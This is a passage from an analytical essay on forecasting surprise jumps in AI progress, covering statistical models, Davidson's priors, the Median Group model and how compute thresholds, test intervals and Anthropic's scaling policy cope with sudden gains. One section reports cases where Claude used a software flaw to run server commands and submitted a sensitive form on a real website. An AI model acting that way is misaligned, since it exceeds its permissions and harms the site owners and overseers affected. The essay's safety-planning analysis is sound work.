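The definition of a "large" jump does not carry over either. AI Impacts required a jump to equal a century of progress at the old rate. For a quantity that grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for the efficiency of AI training, that is a factor of about 10⁷⁸. It makes more sense to define a jump in AI as a multiple, such as a sudden tenfold gain in efficiency, which equals about 1.3 years of progress. The historical rates do not measure how often jumps of that size occur.

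### Counting the same accident twice

Past growth already includes the effect of past surprises. In the trends AI Impacts studied, large jumps supplied an average of 14 per cent of the progress. If that were also true of a quantity that grows sixfold a year, ordinary improvements would multiply it by about 4.7 a year and jumps by about 1.3. A forecaster who extended the sixfold trend and then counted the jumps again would predict 7.7-fold growth a year, and after five years the forecast would be too high by a factor of 3.5.

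Whether adding expected jumps to a trend is a mistake depends on whether any jumps occurred while the trend was being measured. If jumps come once every twenty years on average, a ten-year record has a 61 per cent chance of containing none. A trend fitted to a record without jumps reflects only ordinary improvements, so the forecaster should add the expected jumps. If the record contains a jump, the trend is probably too steep, because ten years contain only half a jump on average.

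Forecasts for language models depend heavily on the year in which the fitted trend starts. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 72 per cent of the efficiency gains they could account for between 2012 and 2023 to the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. A trend fitted from 2012 therefore already includes one advance of that size, and adding an allowance for "another Transformer" counts at least part of it twice. A trend fitted from 2018 leaves out the switch but still includes the part of the Transformer's benefit that grew with scale.

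### Many small steps or a few large ones

A compound Poisson process can represent steady progress and sudden jumps in one model. Steps arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each has a random size D. Total progress after t years is the sum of all the steps so far. Its mean and variance are

mean = λ × t × E(D)

variance = λ × t × E(D²)

where E stands for the average. The variance has two sources. The number of steps varies, which contributes λ × t × E(D)², and so do their sizes, which contributes λ × t × Var(D). Together these equal λ × t × E(D²).

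AI progress multiplies, so D should be measured on a logarithmic scale. Growth of sixfold a year is then an average gain of ln 6, or 1.79, which could come from many small steps or a few large ones:

| | Twenty equal steps a year | One step a year |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each step | 9% improvement | Sixfold improvement |
| Average growth on the log scale | Sixfold a year | Sixfold a year |
| One standard deviation after a year | A factor of 1.5 either way | A factor of 6 either way |
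| Chance of a year with no progress | About 2 in a billion | 37% |
| Chance of 36-fold growth or more in a year | About 1 in 20,000 | 26% |

A forecaster who looked only at the average trend could not tell these two worlds apart. On the original scale, however, mean growth after one year is 6.5-fold with twenty steps and 148-fold with one, because a few very lucky years dominate the second mean. Forecasts of fast-growing quantities should therefore report medians and ranges instead of means.

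If progress comes in equal steps, at an average of λ a year, the standard deviation after t years is √(t/λ) years of progress. A ten-year forecast would typically be off by about eight and a half months of progress if there are twenty steps a year, and by just over three years if there is one.

Large steps add much more to the spread than to the average because the variance depends on the square of their size. Suppose there are twenty steps a year and 1.4 per cent of them supply 14 per cent of the progress, as in AI Impacts' data. Those large steps would produce about 65 per cent of the variance, and the one-year spread would widen from a factor of 1.5 to 1.8.

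A forecaster can roughly estimate λ from past data by dividing the average yearly gain by its standard deviation and squaring the ratio. Farmer and Lafond found that the typical yearly shock to a technology's cost was about three-quarters of its yearly improvement. Ignoring the small constant in their result, this implies a λ of just under two equal steps a year. Recessions and material prices also add to the variation in costs, so the true number of steps is probably higher. The model also cannot represent setbacks, since every step goes forward.

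### Early arrival and the median

A small chance of a very large jump barely affects the median date of a milestone but can multiply the chance that it comes soon. Suppose the trend puts a milestone ten years away, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of three years. Suppose also that each year brings a constant chance h of a discovery big enough to cover all the remaining distance at once. If F(t) is the probability, from the trend alone, of reaching the milestone within t years, the combined probability is

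1 − (1 − F(t)) × exp(−h × t)

| | Trend alone | h = 0.1% a year | h = 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Within 3 years | 1.0% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 5.3% | 13.8% |
| Within 10 years | 50% | 50.5% | 59% |
| Median wait | 10 years | About two weeks less | 9.2 years |

Setting h to 2 per cent makes arrival within two years eleven times as likely but moves the median by only nine months. Two people could therefore nearly agree on the median and still disagree about whether to prepare for arrival within two years.

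The result depends on the jump covering the whole distance. If the same 2 per cent chance applied to a discovery worth three years of progress, the probability of arrival within three years would rise only from 1.0 to about 1.5 per cent. Most surprises in the history of AI, including reasoning models, have been worth less than three years of progress.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, left out trends in AI's abilities. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, and since then had learned only how much effort went into the field and that AGI had not arrived. He asked how likely that person should think AGI was by 2036. He counted a system as AGI only if it cost no more than a person doing the same work.

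He started with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from past successes and failures. The rule treats each year as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success, and assumes that every possible chance is equally likely beforehand. After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). After 64 years without AGI, the chance of AGI is 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20 per cent for the next 16 years.

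Davidson rejected this answer because the rule gives AGI a 50 per cent chance in the first year of research and 91 per cent in the first ten. The rule also has the unit problem. The ten-year figure falls to 83 per cent if a trial lasts two years instead of one, and rises to 99 per cent if it lasts a month.

His solution was to choose a more realistic chance for the first trial. If that chance is 1/N, the chance after n failures becomes

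1 / (N + n/v)

where v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how much each failure counts. A smaller v makes the estimate fall faster. Davidson mostly set v to 1, which gives a 50 per cent chance of success within the first N − 1 trials.

To choose N, he compared AGI with several reference classes:

| Reference class | Implied chance in the first year | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
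| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300 or 1/50 | Most informative |
| Developments that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

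He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 for the initial yearly chance of AGI, with 1/300 as his central value. Starting from 1/300, 64 years without AGI reduce the yearly chance only to 1/364, so AGI's absence so far is weak evidence that it is far away. This gives about a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson then measured effort in other ways. Researchers and computation were both growing fast, so these definitions fit more trials into the years before 2036:

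| What counts as one trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He gave each definition an initial weight of 30 per cent and put the remaining 10 per cent on AGI being impossible. Overall, he estimated an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 per cent chance by 2100. Other plausible inputs gave 1 to 18 per cent for 2036.

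A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's model, called the model "useless" because a "first trial" at AGI has no clear meaning or sensible probability. Davidson's report partly answers this, because the trials do not have to be real events. The same results follow from a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI requires. Someone still has to choose that distribution, though, and Davidson accepts that his choices are highly subjective.

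A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the method should work equally well for mind reading or technology that keeps extending human life. Davidson had tried to guard against such absurd results by assuming that scientists were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020, of which he expected fewer than 0.5 to succeed within a decade. He derived one of his upper limits from this but put little trust in the exact number.

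The more serious weakness is that the estimate leaves out evidence such as AI's mathematical proofs of 2026. If AGI has not arrived by the end of that year, the calendar-year version will give it a 2.6 per cent chance over the following ten years, almost the same yearly chance as in 2020. Davidson offered his estimate as a starting point for people to adjust with such evidence, and forecasters should use it that way.

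The version based on computation also needs new inputs. Davidson assumed that computation would become a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036. In his cautious case, spending on the largest training run would rise over the same period from the $4.6 million he gave for GPT-3 to $100 million. Together, these changes would increase the computation used in the largest run about 2,200-fold. At 4.1-fold growth a year, the estimated rate for notable models, that increase would take about five and a half years instead of sixteen.

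### Counting the missing insights

In 2018, the Median Group, a small research group that studies global catastrophic risks, built a forecast from past discoveries. It listed the major insights behind today's AI, going back to China's Han dynasty, and found that these insights had arrived at a roughly constant rate since 1945. Users of the interactive model guess what share of the necessary insights has already been found, and the model extends the constant rate to estimate when the rest will be.

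The answer depends heavily on that guess. Suppose for simplicity that all the insights so far came between 1945 and 2018. If they were 90 per cent of the total, the rest would take about eight years, until 2026. If they were 80 per cent, the list would be complete in 2036, and if they were half, in 2091.

Users who do not want to guess can choose a Pareto distribution, which allows for the possibility that AGI needs many times more insights than people have found. If n insights have not been enough, the chance that AGI needs more than m is

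(n / m)^a

where a smaller value of a makes a long wait more likely. In a review of AI forecasts, Epoch AI lists the model's probabilities as 4 per cent by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 15 per cent by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. A value of about 0.23 for a, with steady progress since 1945, reproduces these figures closely. The very late median therefore comes from the long tail of the distribution, not from any evidence that AGI needs thousands of insights.

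Epoch AI's staff rated how far they trusted each of five forecasting models, giving the insight model an average weight of 0.03 and Davidson's 0.28. The review questions the insight model's constant rate of discovery, which is too optimistic if researchers have already found the easiest insights and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds it up.

Counting all insights equally is another problem, since the Transformer seems to have contributed far more than most other insights on any such list. The Median Group also tried to separate insights from growth in computing power, and a later version of the model keeps that separation. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grew with computing power, so the effects of insights and computing power are hard to separate in practice.

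In both models, AGI requires discoveries that nobody has made yet, whereas in the earlier example the trend alone would eventually reach the milestone and a discovery could only bring it forward. If AGI needs a missing idea, uncertainty about discoveries also makes late dates much more likely and can move the median back by decades. A forecaster should therefore decide whether a discovery is necessary or merely helpful before allowing for surprise.

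### Putting several models together

Newer forecasts still depend heavily on how the forecaster builds the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) updates the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April. The update moved the median date for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, more because of changes to the model than because of new evidence about AI.

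In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), each forecaster weighted three methods for predicting when coding will be automated, and the model combined the results. The forecasters also estimated that real progress was 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. At that pace, something the scenario put two years ahead would take about 27 to 34 months.

The method of averaging matters most for unlikely early dates. Suppose a trend model gives a 1 per cent chance of AGI within three years and a model that includes surprise discoveries gives 20 per cent. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 10.5 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds, another common method, gives 4.8 per cent. Epoch AI used ordinary averages for models because each model makes different assumptions, and its weight can represent the chance that those assumptions are right. The same reasoning applies to a trend model and a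 surprise model. Averaging their median dates would hide the chance that AGI arrives early.

### Evidence that should change the weight on surprise

A steady record is good evidence against frequent large steps. Suppose a quantity has grown between fourfold and ninefold in each of the last five years, around an average of sixfold. If progress came in small steps arriving at random, averaging twenty a year, the chance of this record would be about 15 per cent. If it came in sixfold steps averaging one a year, the chance would be 0.7 per cent, since every year would have to contain exactly one step. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now favour small steps by about 23 to 1.

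The same record is almost no help in ruling out rare jumps. If a very large jump has a 2 per cent chance each year, the chance of seeing none in five years is 90 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent a year it is 99.5 per cent. Ruling out jumps this rare would take decades of data or a large set of comparable technologies.

The missed AI forecasts of 2025 and 2026 are mostly a reason to use a steeper trend, not to give surprise discoveries more weight. A forecast should allow more for surprise when it covers one narrow test than when it covers a broad index of ability, and more when few people are working on a promising approach.

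Experiments at several scales can provide more direct evidence. If a new method's advantage over the current one keeps growing with more computation, and no company has yet tried it in a large training run, a forecaster has a specific reason to expect a jump and can estimate its size. If the advantage shrinks with scale, an impressive small-scale result should change the forecast very little.

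## Safety planning for surprise discoveries

Nobody can predict when a surprise discovery will happen, so precautions can't be scheduled around it. Many of today's precautions still depend on fairly smooth progress, because they take effect at a certain amount of training computation, at the next scheduled test or on a planned date. A new method could make a model dangerous before any of those points.

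### Thresholds set by training computation

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and a note in *AI Act Documents* says its safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that these duties would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

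Computation is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training. The threshold fails if a new method changes the relationship between computation and capability. If a discovery cut the computation needed for a given ability to one-sixth, a developer could match a model that took almost 6 × 10²⁵ operations and stay under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With the thousandfold saving that Byrnes imagines, 10²³ operations would be enough to match a model that took 10²⁶.

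Gradual progress also weakens the threshold, but less seriously. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years later using a thirty-sixth of the computation. By then the leading models are usually far more capable, so the law still covers the models it is mainly meant to cover. A sudden efficiency gain, by contrast, could put a leading model below the threshold.

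Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission treat a model below the threshold like one above it if its capabilities are equivalent, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to such a model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their global turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But somebody has to notice the model first, and the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The unit is least likely to be watching a small developer that has never come near the threshold.

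### Test intervals and safety margins

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since July, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Companies that sign the EU's Code reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework no longer works. According to the law firm Kennedys, they also run lighter tests at chosen trigger points between these reassessments.

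Earlier frameworks set more exact intervals for testing. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better methods, or after six months of improvements after pretraining. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

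A safety margin allows for growth between tests. With a fourfold margin, a company acts when a model is still a factor of four below the level it considers dangerous. If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year and tests are t years apart, the gain between tests is

g^t

At sixfold growth a year, the gain between quarterly tests is 6^0.25, or about 1.6-fold. A fourfold margin easily covers that gain and would last just over nine months, but it does not cover a single sixfold jump.

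| Time between tests | Gain at sixfold a year | Same, with one sixfold jump | Gain at 25-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 7.0-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 3 months | 1.6-fold | 9.4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 6 months | 2.4-fold | 14.7-fold | 5.0-fold |
| 12 months | 6-fold | 36-fold | 25-fold |

The last column combines growth in computation with growth in efficiency. Training computation for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so effective compute has grown about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold margin lasts five months, so tests run every six months could miss a dangerous model even without a surprise discovery.

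A sixfold jump is plausible. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models produced an even larger gain, although it came over several releases.

Testing more often shortens the time that a jump goes unnoticed but does not make the jump smaller. If a jump is equally likely on any day, the average delay before the next test is six weeks with quarterly testing and about two weeks with monthly testing. But Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

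A wider margin requires a company to put safeguards in place earlier. To cover one sixfold jump as well as a quarter's ordinary growth, the company needs a 9.4-fold margin. If no jump comes, it will have put its safeguards in place 15 months early instead of three.

Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer. In a 2024 review that is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer's size. It dropped the number because it considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. A new method could end that smoothness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists possible sudden changes with scale among the limitations of the company's safety argument.

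### Plans tied to a forecast date

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one of these goals, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic had warned that progress on a research problem "may be hard to predict", and it met the 1 January 2027 target almost three months early.

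Safety research can finish earlier or later than planned, and the danger it is meant to address can also arrive early or late. Framework text from METR (2025), written in the terms of the EU's Code, includes an estimate of when a company's models may reach higher levels of risk. Such an estimate helps with hiring and budgets, but if a safeguard is due only shortly before the estimated date, it may not be ready when the danger arrives.

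Suppose a company expects a dangerous capability in July 2028 and plans to finish the matching safeguard six months earlier, in January. A jump equal to one year of progress would bring the capability forward to July 2027, six months before the safeguard is ready. The company can avoid this gap by deciding not to train or use the model until the safeguard works, instead of relying on a date. The resulting delay is open-ended, which is hard to accept when competitors are close.

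### Triggers based on measured capability

Capability thresholds apply no matter when or how a model gained the capability. Anthropic's policy sets them for help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reports that OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

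These triggers are only as reliable as the tests behind them. In August 2026 Anthropic was less confident about an unreleased model than about earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that an earlier finding that the model Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. If every recent model already passes a test, that test would not detect a new method that made the next model ten times as capable. Companies therefore have to keep paying for harder tests, and the hardest ones take the longest to build and run.

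A test can also miss an ability that the model already has. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had run some of its tests without chain-of-thought prompting, which can greatly improve a model's answers. If somebody discovers a better technique after a model is released, the old test result is out of date even though the model has not changed.

Even a good test needs a threshold suited to the kind of surprise it is meant to detect. One part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires the rate of AI progress to double, compared with its fastest sustained pace over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the increase. A human discovery that doubled the rate of progress for one year would not meet this part of the threshold, however large its effect. The other part, whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff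 at a competitive cost, has no such condition and would give better warning.

Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic makes no unconditional promise about the latter. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

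### Tests after a change of method

A rule requiring new tests after every large change of method would address surprise discoveries most directly. Anthropic's policy has similar rules, which require an extra analysis when the company publicly releases a model much more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of certain kinds. Both rules depend on the company recognising the change in capability or risk, so a change of method alone does not trigger them.

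Researchers change training methods constantly, and fully assessing each change would take up most of the testers' time, but it is hard to decide which changes are large enough to need it. A company could compare each new method with the old one at several scales, and run the full assessment only if the projected gain would use up at least half of its safety margin on a logarithmic scale. For a fourfold margin, that is a twofold gain.

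Researchers can badly underestimate a method like the Transformer from small experiments, because its advantage grows with scale. The company would have to keep comparing the method with existing ones as it scaled up, and run some tests during the first large training run. Stopping the run for tests would leave expensive chips idle, but the company could avoid most of that cost by testing saved copies of the model while training continues.

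### Reporting unexpected results

Outsiders can prepare for a surprise only if they hear about it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October between scheduled reports, describes four kinds of unintended behaviour. In one, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In another, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved US government websites, so Anthropic informed the agencies and the White House. The company found that the cases had done little real harm.

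These are reports of bad behaviour, which a company might publish anyway to show that it is careful. A report that a new training method works ten times better than expected would be more useful for anticipating a jump, but it would also help competitors. Reporting confidentially to a regulator would reduce that problem. So would having evaluators inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, who could see an unexpected result before anybody decided how to describe it.

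If researchers reported every surprise, the important reports would be hard to find. Dunbar found that surprises are frequent even in a single biology laboratory, and AI companies run far more experiments. A reporting rule therefore needs a threshold, such as a gain several times larger than the team had predicted in writing. Without the written prediction, researchers could convince themselves that they had expected the result. Accidental findings about model behaviour, such as emergent misalignment, need a separate reporting route because they may not change any score.

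### Response plans and broader research

A response plan settles in advance who can stop a training run, who must be told and which safeguards come first. Writing and rehearsing the plan mainly takes staff time, which is a small burden compared with a delay. Regulators need plans as well. The EU Code's drafters wanted it to allow emergency updates that take effect immediately, though only in very rare cases.

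Anthropic's policy includes a plan for a situation that a surprise discovery could create. The company will delay development if it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until the company can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This second condition, about competitors, may rarely be met. Hill and Stein found that structural biologists greatly overestimated their risk of being scooped. If AI companies misjudge their rivals in the same way, a company with a long lead will usually think its lead is short.

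Plans for a sudden jump also need safety methods that work on whatever kind of AI arrives. If Byrnes is right that AGI will come from a new kind of algorithm, methods that depend on reading a language model's written reasoning may be of little use. Spreading safety research over several kinds of AI reduces this risk but slows work on the models people use today.

A simple calculation suggests how much to spend. Let p be the chance that a new kind of AI replaces today's, and x the share of research devoted to it. If each doubling of effort in an area brings the same benefit, and both outcomes are equally important, the best x maximises

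p × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − x)

The share of effort, x, should equal the probability, p, so a 10 per cent chance justifies about 10 per cent of the effort. The true share could be smaller, because researchers can do little useful work on a system nobody has designed. It could be larger if the new system left less time for research after it arrived.

### The case against preparing too much

Suppose a precaution costs C a year and would prevent a share e of a loss L if a jump occurred. With a yearly chance p of a jump, the precaution is worth its cost if

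p × e × L > C

Historically, a given trend has had about one large jump per thousand years. At that rate, a precaution that prevents half the loss from a jump is worthwhile only if the loss is more than 2,000 times the precaution's yearly cost. If the chance of a jump is 2 per cent a year, the loss needs to be only 100 times the yearly cost. A large enough catastrophe would justify almost any precaution by this test, so the test is little help when people disagree about how bad the worst outcome is.

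Early precautions can also prove unnecessary. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model showed some ability to copy itself and act independently. A year later the company decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not call for those safeguards, and it required further tests instead. If false alarms like this delay products, companies may become less willing to act on the next alarm.

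The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting on thin evidence may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, especially if capabilities improve suddenly. The report describes two approaches that could ease the dilemma: early-warning systems that trigger agreed measures when new evidence of risk appears, and rules that require evidence of safety before a model is released. It does not recommend particular policies.

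Research on decisions under deep uncertainty covers cases where people cannot agree on the probabilities. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation recommend testing each plan against many possible futures and favouring one that does reasonably well in most of them over one that is best in a single forecast. They also want the plan to change as evidence comes in. London's long-term flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, for example, sets out different defences for different rises in sea level, and planners can bring decisions forward if the water rises faster than expected.

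By this standard, response plans and reporting are better than very wide margins because they are useful whether progress is smooth or sudden. The comparison with floods is limited, though, because sea level doesn't rise sixfold between two measurements, so London's planners can wait for the signal before they start building. An AI company might see the signal on the same day the danger arrives, so it would need to have much of its response ready beforehand.

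### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes several rules that don't depend on a forecast date. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. There would also be a waiting period during which a much more capable model may not help improve future models. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen.

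For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The company has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

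The waiting period suits a surprise because it starts when the model arrives rather than on a calendar date. If a model is far more capable than the trend implied, the company has two weeks to find out before the model speeds up the next round of research. But two weeks is short compared with the warning lost. If the trend is sixfold growth per year, a sudden sixfold jump removes about a year of warning.

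Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, used throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

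The 60- to 90-day estimate assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Because research continues during the six-week pretraining delay, he estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead while barely slowing the development of dangerous AI.

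Critics want much more caution than Amodei proposes. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop instead of slowing down slightly. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. A 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts Amodei's assumption that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

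Lifland would rather limit the computation that companies use for AI research than block models at certain capability thresholds. Such a limit would help with surprises because it slows research without anybody having to detect a dangerous ability. It would also reduce the number of experiments, and so probably the number of accidental discoveries. But if a discovery greatly reduced the computation that research needs, the limit would have to fall too. The EU's threshold has the same weakness.

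The 14-day wait leaves a different gap, because it restricts how Anthropic uses a new model but doesn't stop its researchers from reusing the method that produced it. If a discovery caused the jump, they could use older models to help them start applying it to the next model the same day. A rule designed for surprise discoveries would also delay the next large training run that uses the new method until the company had tested the first model made with it.
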